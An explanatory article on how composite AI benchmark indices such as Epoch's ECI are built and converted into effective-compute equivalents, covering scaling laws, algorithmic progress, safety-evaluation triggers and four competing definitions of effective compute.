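# Converting composite AI capability scores into effective-compute equivalents

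## Why turn a capability score into an amount of compute

Effective compute expresses an AI model's capability as the amount of computation that a specified, fixed training method would have needed to produce an equally capable model. Public estimates can start from a composite capability index, which merges a model's results on many tests into one score. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its scale puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

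The scale of a capability score can't show on its own whether a 20-point gap between two models is large, because its makers could have stretched or shifted the scale without changing how well it fits the test results. Training compute has a unit, a true zero and a price. Converting the score into compute therefore lets us express the gap as how much larger the weaker model's training run would have had to be to close it.

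### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as science questions, mathematics problems or bugs in real software, with a rule for scoring the answers, usually as the percentage correct. Each benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. Epoch AI points out that a bad model and a far worse one can both score 0%, and a good model and a superb one can both score 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. OpenAI's early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much the better model. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both score very highly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

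Models improve so fast that most benchmarks are useful for only months or a few years before they saturate. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are so close together, and so close to the highest score yet seen, that the differences could be noise. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they divided the gap between the highest and fifth-highest scores by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce. They then converted this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the scores get closer together. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks the index was 0.7 or higher, meaning the gap was at most about 0.6 standard errors.

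The count of 29 is uncertain. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. When they varied that choice, most benchmarks moved into a different band of the index, though the ranking stayed much the same. Saturation was more common among benchmarks over five years old (55%) than among those under two (43%), but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

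Tracking progress over five years therefore requires more than one test. Switching to a harder benchmark whenever models approach the maximum score on the old one doesn't produce a continuous series, because 60% on the new test and 95% on the old one are not comparable. Ho and colleagues instead used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate every benchmark's difficulty and every model's capability on one shared scale. Models with scores on both an easy test and a hard one link the two, so even models with no test in common get comparable numbers. The ECI uses the same approach.

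The conversion assumes that one number can represent a model's ability, which is not strictly true. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts only the operations required to train the final version of a system, leaving out experiments and failed runs. Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed rather than a total number of operations.

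Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used for training, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, describes two main methods. The first multiplies chip time by chip speed. OpenAI's ImageGPT used about 2,500 days of V100 chip time, and a V100 can do up to 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second. At an assumed 30% of that peak speed, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The second method counts the operations directly. For every token (fragment of text) a language model processes in training, each parameter (adjustable number) requires about two operations, plus about four more to work out how to adjust it. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. By that rule, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

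These estimates can be rough. Epoch AI grades its entries as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or about 31, each with 90% confidence. GPT-4 is in the loosest grade because its estimate rests on secondhand reports.

The original transformer, the 2017 model whose design underlies today's language models, took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP to train. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26, some 70 million times as much. Over such a range, it makes more sense to compare amounts of compute by ratio than by difference. An order of magnitude is a factor of 10, and an e-fold, the unit of the natural logarithm, is a factor of e, about 2.718. Grok 4's training compute is 7.9 orders of magnitude, or 18.1 e-folds, above the original transformer's.

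| Compute multiplied by | Orders of magnitude | E-folds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 4.61 |

The factor of 5 matters because the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

### Scaling laws and the conversion

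The evidence that capability improves at a steady rate with compute goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of widely varying size and measured their loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token of a text. When they chose the model size well for the compute budget, loss fell as a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cut the loss by about 11%, whether the starting run was small or large. The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude.

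A power law of this kind is an observation about particular models and data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, calls it a local empirical model because different experiments give different slopes. Its version of the formula also includes a floor below which the loss cannot fall. Theorists are still working out why the power law appears. One popular suggestion, discussed in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), is that it comes from power laws already present in text, such as the way a few words account for most of what people write.

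Loss is also not the same thing as a benchmark score. To get from compute to capability, Ho and colleagues assume a relation of the same general character:

C = k ln F + b

Here C is the model's capability on the index's underlying scale, and F is its training compute. The exchange rate k is the capability gained from each e-fold increase in compute. The last term, b, is the part of capability that compute doesn't account for, and it represents the quality of the training recipe, meaning the algorithms, data and procedures. A better recipe raises b, so the same compute yields a higher score.

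Suppose a developer trains a model on 10^25 FLOP with a new recipe, and it reaches a score that would take 10^27 FLOP with the old recipe. Measured against the old recipe, the model's effective compute is 10^27 FLOP, 100 times what the developer used. Nobody has to train the larger model, because the analyst fits a line through existing models and extends it. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, with their average k of 0.168, a hundredfold difference in compute corresponds to 0.77 units of capability, compared with 0.56 between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

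Epoch AI sometimes uses similar reasoning to fill gaps in its database. When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch fits curves of benchmark score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curves to estimate how much compute would account for the model's scores. It warns users to exclude these entries from any study of how scores depend on compute, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

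### Bigger runs or better methods

New models improve on old ones partly because developers use more compute and partly because they use it more efficiently. Both happen at once, so rising scores alone don't show how much each contributes. Forecasts depend on this breakdown because either trend could change. Growth in training compute could slow, which Ho and colleagues note would slow capability gains. Progress in methods could speed up if AI systems take over more of the research.

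Converting capability scores into effective compute puts them on the same scale as physical training compute. Dividing a year's growth in effective compute by the growth in physical training compute gives the algorithmic residual, the part that larger training runs do not explain. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Taken at face value, this estimate implies that better methods have contributed about as much as the fivefold annual growth in training compute. But their estimates range from a factor of 1, meaning no progress, to a factor of 50.

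Splitting progress in this way requires only the ratio of effective compute at two dates. The quality of the reference recipe cancels out of that ratio, so nobody has to know any model's absolute effective compute. The result still depends on the exchange rate, k, because effective compute grows by a factor of exp(ΔC/k), where ΔC is the change in capability. A modest error in k therefore becomes a large error in the result, which accounts for most of the spread from 1 to 50.

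Using a single ratio also assumes that better methods help small and large runs equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt this. At the performance a transformer reaches with 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations tested in the paper together gave only about a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, an older design. At 2023 compute levels, the switch from LSTM to transformer alone accounted for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If these results hold, "sixfold a year" is an average over long periods of little progress and a few large jumps, and it may not carry over from one scale to another.

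### When to run safety tests

Thorough tests for dangerous capabilities take time, so a developer needs a rule for when a new model differs enough from the last one to justify them. Raw training compute is a poor measure of that difference, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with less compute. A fixed FLOP threshold also becomes less useful as more models cross it. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030, which could make that threshold hard to use in regulation.

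Developers have written effective compute into their safety policies. In 2023 OpenAI promised to evaluate its frontier models at every doubling of effective compute during training, as quoted in Zvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) also uses the idea in its highest risk level for model autonomy, where one example is a model that can find and validate a twofold gain in compute efficiency by itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for a comprehensive assessment once a model reached four times the effective compute of the last model to undergo one, but described how to measure effective compute as an open research question. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

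A trigger of this sort requires an estimate of one particular model's effective compute while that model is still in training. The threshold may be a multiple of an earlier model's effective compute, but the decision depends on which side of it the new model falls, and averaging over dozens of other models doesn't help settle that. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, a fourfold increase in effective compute is worth only about 0.23 units of capability, and their ten best models all lay within about 0.2 units of each other. It would therefore be hard to tell from a public index of that kind whether a model had just crossed the threshold. Anthropic planned to measure effective compute during training on its own weighted collection of datasets, which might detect smaller differences.

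### Noticing an acceleration

If AI systems come to do much of AI research, progress might speed up sharply, and governments and developers would want to know early. Ho and colleagues tested whether capability scores could provide that warning by simulating a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. Their method detected the change within two to three months under moderate noise. In simulations without any acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so an alarm justifies little more than a closer look.

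The same method, applied to real data, found a break in April 2024, after which frontier capability rose 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four capability measures. The trend was two to three times as steep for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may cover a narrower range of abilities than it appears to.

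Detecting acceleration is the least demanding use of the conversion, because k has to be constant but doesn't have to be known. If k is constant, a doubling in points gained per year is also a doubling in e-folds of effective compute gained per year. Explaining the acceleration is harder. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raises the possibility that a jump in results comes from an unusually large increase in training compute that developers cannot sustain. A developer that went from multiplying its training compute by 5 each year to multiplying it by 25 would double the contribution from compute without any better methods, because ln 25 is twice ln 5. To rule that out, an analyst has to subtract the part due to compute, which requires a value for k.

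*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check that conclusion.

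## How a composite capability score is built

Any conversion into compute starts from a capability score, so errors in the score carry through to the result. The ECI and the earlier index by Ho and colleagues both use one equation to predict how model m will score on benchmark b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Capability and difficulty lie on the same scale, and only the gap between them affects the prediction. When the two are equal, the predicted score is 50%. It approaches 100% for models far above the benchmark's difficulty and 0% for models far below it.

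The equation comes from item response theory, a statistical method for comparing students who sat different exams. It normally uses right and wrong answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each model's overall percentage on a benchmark because question-by-question results are unavailable for many benchmarks. They expected scores to rise roughly in a straight line with capability, except where a benchmark was too easy or too hard, and the S-curve is a smooth version of that pattern. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted their data about as well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve, where 1 is a perfect fit), so the test results are not enough to identify the exact curve.

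### Difficulty and slope

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
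| 150 | 59% | 72% |

For a model at 140, C − D is −5.4. Multiplying by WeirdML's slope gives −0.43, and σ(−0.43) is 0.39, or 39%.

Solving the equation for C gives C = D + ln(p/(1 − p))/α, where p is the score as a fraction. Going from 20% to 80% moves ln(p/(1 − p)) from −1.39 to 1.39, a rise of 2.77. Dividing by each benchmark's slope gives about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. The slope is shallower when a benchmark's tasks vary more in difficulty, because scores then rise gradually over a wider range of capability.

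A benchmark with a steep slope measures capability precisely, but only over a narrow range. At the midpoint, one ECI point adds about 5 percentage points to the expected ARC-AGI score and 2 to the expected WeirdML score. At 95% on ARC-AGI, one ECI point adds only 1 percentage point. A chance error of 2 percentage points on ARC-AGI shifts the implied capability by 0.4 ECI points at the midpoint and by about 2 near the top. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives a similar example from a simplified model of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where a score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75 and a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4.

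### The first fit

Analysts can't observe capability or difficulty directly, so they infer both from the pattern of scores. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 80% on the first and 50% on the second, so the second is harder by ln 4/0.1, or about 14 points. Model B takes only the second benchmark and scores 80%, which puts it 14 points above model A. The equation then predicts that model B would score 94% on the first benchmark.

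Real scores are noisy and the slopes are also unknown, so a fit requires many overlapping results. The 1,324 scores that Ho and colleagues collected cover only about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. They excluded any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then used least squares, adjusting every capability, difficulty and slope together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and observed scores. After fitting, the typical gap was about 10 percentage points.

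Epoch AI used least squares for the ECI as well until November 2026. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which covers versions of the index for single fields such as mathematics, still uses it and gives the quantity to minimise:

Σ(predicted score − observed score)² + [0.1/(M + 2B − 2)] × [Σ(α_b² + D_b²) + ΣC_m²]

The first sum measures how far the predictions are from the actual scores. The rest is a small penalty on large parameter values, which makes the fit easier to compute. With M models and B benchmarks, a full fit has M + 2B − 2 free parameters: a capability for each model, plus a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, minus two that the analyst sets by convention. Ho and colleagues had 253 free parameters and about five scores per parameter.

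Some of those parameters are much less certain than others. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model had done well on them. If the best model scores 2% on a new test, the equation puts the test's difficulty 19 points above that model's capability with a slope of 0.2, but 39 points above it with a slope of 0.1. Scores near zero give little information about which slope is right, so the difficulty estimate can change a lot once stronger models take the test.

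### The Bayesian version

The current ECI uses a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single best one. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Emilia Álvarez and Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: it provides a sounder basis for the uncertainty estimates, and it allows direct comparisons between models.

The data have also grown. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes 32 from outside leaderboards. The other 14, mostly older tests, use scores reported by developers. Developers may choose flattering results to report. Epoch limits this bias by including its own tests and independent leaderboards, which publish scores whatever the outcome.

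Before fitting, Epoch adjusts the raw scores so that 0% means no better than guessing and 100% means every answerable question right. On a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing earns 25%, a raw score of 70% becomes 60%. In the first version of FrontierMath, 43% of the problems outside the hardest tier had errors, so Epoch treats a raw score of 57% as 100%.

If a model has several results on one benchmark, for example at different levels of thinking effort, Epoch keeps the highest. Thinking for longer can raise a model's ECI, but it uses computation while the model is answering, which training compute doesn't include. An analyst who converts the score into training compute will therefore credit any gain from longer thinking to the training run.

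To enter the index, a model needs at least four adjusted scores between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI then uses all the model's scores, including those outside that range. The earlier rule accepted any four scores, so a model could qualify with results so close to 0% or 100% that they barely constrained the estimate of its capability.

The Bayesian version also treats noise differently. Ordinary least squares gives a miss of 5 percentage points the same weight anywhere on the curve. Epoch now describes the scatter of scores with a beta distribution, a family of curves confined to values between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score and s_b is the benchmark's own noise level, the standard deviation is

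2 s_b √(μ(1 − μ))

The noise equals s_b at an expected score of 50% and falls to 0.44 s_b at 95%, where the S-curve is 19% as steep as at its midpoint. If the noise stayed constant, a score of 95% would measure capability about 5.3 times less precisely than a score of 50%, which matches the widening in the FrontierMath example. Because the noise shrinks, the measurement is only about 2.3 times less precise. High scores therefore have more influence on the capability estimate than they would under constant noise.

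Epoch's model can't handle a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes these to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the index depends on how Epoch makes this adjustment. The formula for the beta distribution includes the logarithm of the distance between a score and 100%, which is −6.9 for a score of 99.9% but −9.2 for 99.99%. The choice of replacement value can therefore affect the estimates, especially for strong models with several perfect scores.

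For each model, Epoch AI publishes the mean of the plausible values as the ECI, with a 90% credible interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Among early reasoning models, it gave OpenAI's o1 an ECI of 142.7, with an interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro an ECI of 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The two intervals overlap, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. The intervals don't account for the possibility that the equation or the set of benchmarks is a poor choice.

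### A scale without a natural zero or unit

Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each difference C − D unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved. Test data therefore cannot determine the zero point or the size of a unit. An analyst has to choose both, which is why two parameters are subtracted in the count above.

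Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They repeated the fit with other benchmarks in WinoGrande's place, and the estimates changed very little.

In the Bayesian version, Epoch first makes the difficulties add up to 0 and the slopes multiply to 1. It then rescales and shifts the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch does this separately for each posterior sample, so those two scores have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

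Ratios of ECI scores have no meaning because the scale's zero is arbitrary. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but that doesn't make it 15% more capable. The equation does give differences between scores a meaning. A rise of 10 points multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark, p/(1 − p), by the same factor whatever its starting score. The factor is about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record ECI of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which is 24 points above GPT-5, or 1.2 times the gap between the two anchor models.

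Epoch AI chose 130 and 150 to put the scores in a convenient range. The numbers don't measure how much compute went into training either model. If Epoch had chosen 0 and 100 instead, every capability difference ΔC would be five times as large, and so would the exchange rate k that an analyst measured on the new scale. Effective compute depends on ΔC/k, so it would not change.

The scores and the exchange rate must come from the same scale. Dividing the 20-point gap between the two anchor models by 0.168, the k that Ho and colleagues found on their own scale, would give 119 e-folds, an absurd factor of more than 10^51. Even within the ECI, scores can shift whenever Epoch adds data and refits the model. Epoch also says it may revisit the two anchor points, so a value of k measured on one version of the index may not suit the next.

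### No compute or dates in the fit

Epoch fits the equation using only benchmark scores. It excludes models released before 2023 because data from that period are sparse, but the equation has no term for a model's release date, developer or training compute.

Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities without using training compute as an input, then plotted the estimates against compute. Capabilities rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. This relationship is a finding, because the fit could have produced scores with no such pattern. If compute had been an input, converting the scores back into compute would have been partly circular.

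Dates can still influence the fit indirectly, because people tend to write new benchmarks that challenge current models. Ho and colleagues found that benchmark difficulty had risen over time along with capability. The fit can separate difficulty from capability only because enough models have scores on both older and newer benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues also checked their scores against an outside measure, METR's time horizon. This is how long a task can take a human and still be completed by a model at a given success rate. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models that had both numbers and tested it on the rest. The composite score predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. FrontierMath alone reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. The result suggests that the composite captures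 something beyond the tests in it. This check would be less independent today, because Epoch has since added METR's time horizons to the ECI's benchmarks.

### Testing the one-number assumption

If one number fully described a model's ability, the residuals (observed minus predicted scores) would look like random noise. Ho and colleagues' predictions from one number explained most of the variation on well-covered benchmarks, with an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

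The gaps between models' actual and predicted scores are partly systematic. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude models scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which asks models to work out where images come from, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on tasks involving images. Differences in test conditions could explain some of the GeoBench result, which came from an outside source. They are less likely to explain the SWE-bench Verified result, because Epoch ran that benchmark itself with a consistent setup.

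Ho and colleagues recount that Epoch's Greg Burnham found a similar split in essentially the same data. He looked for the few underlying dimensions that best explain the differences between models' scores, and found that two accounted for most of the differences. The first roughly matched the general capability score. He called the second "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

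Epoch AI measures this kind of specialisation on the ECI scale with separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates a model's capability using only the benchmarks in one field. In Epoch's example, a model has an ECI of 160 in mathematics but 155 overall. It performs as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160, and less well elsewhere. The 5-point difference is a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

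With these versions, a single model can have more than one defensible score. At any fixed rate for converting scores to compute, the mathematics score in Epoch's example would imply a larger training run than the general score, although the developer trained the model only once. The versions can't be used to compare how fast models have improved at mathematics and at software, because Epoch scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

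## What effective compute means: four definitions

Writers on AI progress use "effective compute" for at least four quantities. The first is a model's training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. The second is the compute at which the scaling curve for a chosen family of models reaches the model's score. The third is how much more compute would have matched one particular improvement, and the fourth is an expert estimate of the equivalent compute. The four can coincide for a conventional model, but in harder cases they differ, by a factor of 2 in one example below and by more than 70 in another. For some capabilities, no equivalent amount of compute exists.

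### Bookkeeping: compute times multipliers

The simplest definition is a running account. A developer spends F operations on training and uses several methods that each cut the compute needed for a given result by some factor, its compute multiplier. Effective compute is then

F × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that these multipliers are often about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10. Combining one of each would turn a run of 10^25 FLOP into 2.4 × 10^26 effective FLOP.

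Forecasters have long converted expected algorithmic progress into equivalent increases in training compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the practice to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* likewise forecasts the "physical FLOP" available each year, then adjusts the figure for better algorithms to get "effective FLOP".

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates the multiplication with a plot of capability against training compute, on which better software shifts the whole curve to the left. In the equation C = k ln F + b, a multiplier of m raises b by k ln m and leaves k unchanged. This method therefore assumes that an improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. It also assumes that the effects of separate improvements multiply.

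Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the second assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by undoing four changes that developers had made to the transformer since 2017. Multiplying the four separate effects predicted a combined gain of 3.55×, but undoing all four together showed a gain of only 1.33×. For the whole change from the LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplying would have predicted 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. Swapping parts one at a time can exaggerate what each contributes, because an old part may not fit well with the newer parts around it. The models were tiny, and the size of the shortfall depends on the method. Comparing individual training curves instead of fitted scaling curves gives a combined gain of 2.7× rather than 1.33×.

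Bookkeeping requires the developer's actual training compute and a list of multipliers, and outsiders often have neither. It doesn't use a capability score.

### Reference-family equivalent: reading a score back through a curve

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) starts from the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks, which cover knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. Base models have not been trained to follow instructions. The models came from 21 families. Models in a family share a training recipe but differ in size, such as Meta's Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

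Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis to condense eight benchmark scores into fewer numbers. This method finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. The first component, a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, captured nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasized mathematics and code, the third mainly programming, and the three together captured about 97%. The method suits a nearly complete table of scores. Ruan and colleagues had to fill in less than 1% of theirs, but most of the possible scores behind a composite index like the ECI are missing.

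Within each family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9. This high R² is weaker evidence than it seems, because a family usually has only three to five models, and a line can fit so few points well by chance. The lines had different intercepts and slopes across families, so a given amount of compute produced more capability in some families than in others.

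The conversion to compute takes three steps. Ruan and colleagues first combine the components into a single score for the task they want to predict. Next they fit a straight line to that score against log compute, using only the models in a reference family. Finally they solve the line for compute. In the notation used here, with C as the score, the result is

equivalent compute = exp((C − b_ref)/k_ref)

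where k_ref and b_ref are the slope and intercept of the reference family. With Llama-2 as the reference, the answer is in Llama-2-equivalent FLOP: the amount of training compute at which a Llama-2 model would have matched the model in question.

Suppose the reference family has a slope of 0.168 and reaches a score of 1.2 at 10^24 FLOP. A new model scores 1.6. The difference of 0.4 corresponds to 2.4 e-folds of compute, or a factor of about 11, so the new model's equivalent compute is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The calculation works even if the model's developer never disclosed how much compute it used.

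Ruan and colleagues tested the capability scores by fitting their curves to 47 models, none of which had used more compute than Llama-2 7B, and predicting the results of 30 others. They predicted performance on tasks such as unscrambling words much more accurately from the scores than from raw training compute. They also registered forecasts in May 2024 and later checked them against 20 newer models. These tests are good evidence for the scores but provide little evidence about the FLOP figures attached to them, because converting a score into Llama-2 FLOP only relabels the axis of the plot, and any other reference family would have produced the same predictions. The Llama-2 line is based on three models, and the equivalent for anything stronger than the 70-billion-parameter version is an extrapolation.

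The weights on the components also change with the task, so one model can have different Llama-2 equivalents for arithmetic and for agentic tasks. A composite index avoids this by assigning each model a single C.

Bookkeeping and the reference-family equivalent agree when a model's recipe has the same slope k as the reference. Substituting C = k ln F + b into the formula then gives F × exp((b − b_ref)/k), where the exponential factor is the recipe's total multiplier. If the slopes differ, no single multiplier makes the two definitions match at every scale.

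### Counterfactual gain: what one improvement is worth

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. Researchers had tested these techniques on different benchmarks, so the raw improvements weren't comparable. Davidson and colleagues translated each one into a compute-equivalent gain:

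1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute F, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same F, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute F′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher performance.
4. Divide F′ by F.

The training should be compute-optimal throughout, meaning that the split between model size and amount of text gives the best result for the compute.

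One of their cases is a program that checks candidate solutions to mathematics problems. Training the checker on whether each step was right, instead of only the final answer, raised the score by 8 percentage points. A model with about 200 times the training compute scored 20 points higher. If scores rise linearly with log compute, k is 20/ln 200, or 3.8 points per e-fold, and an 8-point gain is equivalent to about 8 times the training compute.

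Most of their other figures are lower bounds. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, outperformed GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain is more than 20. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, so its gain there is 1. The gain for InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions, varies even more. It is more than 3,900 when measured by human judges' preferences, but there is no gain on many standard language benchmarks.

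A compute-equivalent gain therefore applies only to one improvement, on one benchmark, at one scale. An analyst who entered 3,900 in a bookkeeping calculation would be treating a narrow gain as a gain in general capability. Davidson and colleagues warn against this, and they place little confidence in any single estimate.

The same question can apply to a whole generation of models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much initial training to match the reasoning model o1 on three science and mathematics benchmarks. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) expresses the idea as a rate, by calculating how many years of better methods would lower a model's loss as much as doubling its compute would.

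### Judged equivalence: leaving it to experts

No single benchmark can compare the weakest and strongest models from a long enough period, so METR (2025), in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, based its definition on expert judgment. It defines the effective-compute scale-up between two models as the factor by which a team would have had to increase training compute to match the later model, using the algorithms available when the earlier one was developed. The team gets about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale. A hypothetical panel of experts decides what counts as a match, using benchmarks and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value. METR preferred this to the traditional measure, accuracy at predicting text, because that measure misses improvements made after initial training.

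The survey asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, how likely it was that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as large a relative increase in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters. Because the question compares two periods, participants could answer it without estimating the increase in either one.

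The panel was hypothetical, so the study produced probabilities rather than a measured exchange rate. METR also found signs in the written answers that some participants had understood the concepts differently. That is a serious weakness in a definition that depends on judgment, and a sample of 18 people is too small to show how much it matters.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses judgment in the other direction, to estimate what a given increase in effective compute would yield. It measures capability by rank among human professionals, so moving from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 100th-best is a tenfold improvement. It estimates that six orders of magnitude more effective compute would yield an improvement of eight orders of magnitude in rank, along with a fourfold increase in speed and a thousand times as many copies.

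### A small model trained on far more text than is optimal

Developers often train a small model well past the compute-optimal point because a small model is cheaper to run. A formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, and that Gundlach and colleagues also use, shows the effect on the accounts. It predicts the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

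A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.95 and takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A model with 26 billion parameters would reach the same loss with 2.3 trillion tokens and 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. These figures are approximate because 15 trillion tokens is far beyond the range of the data used to fit the formula.

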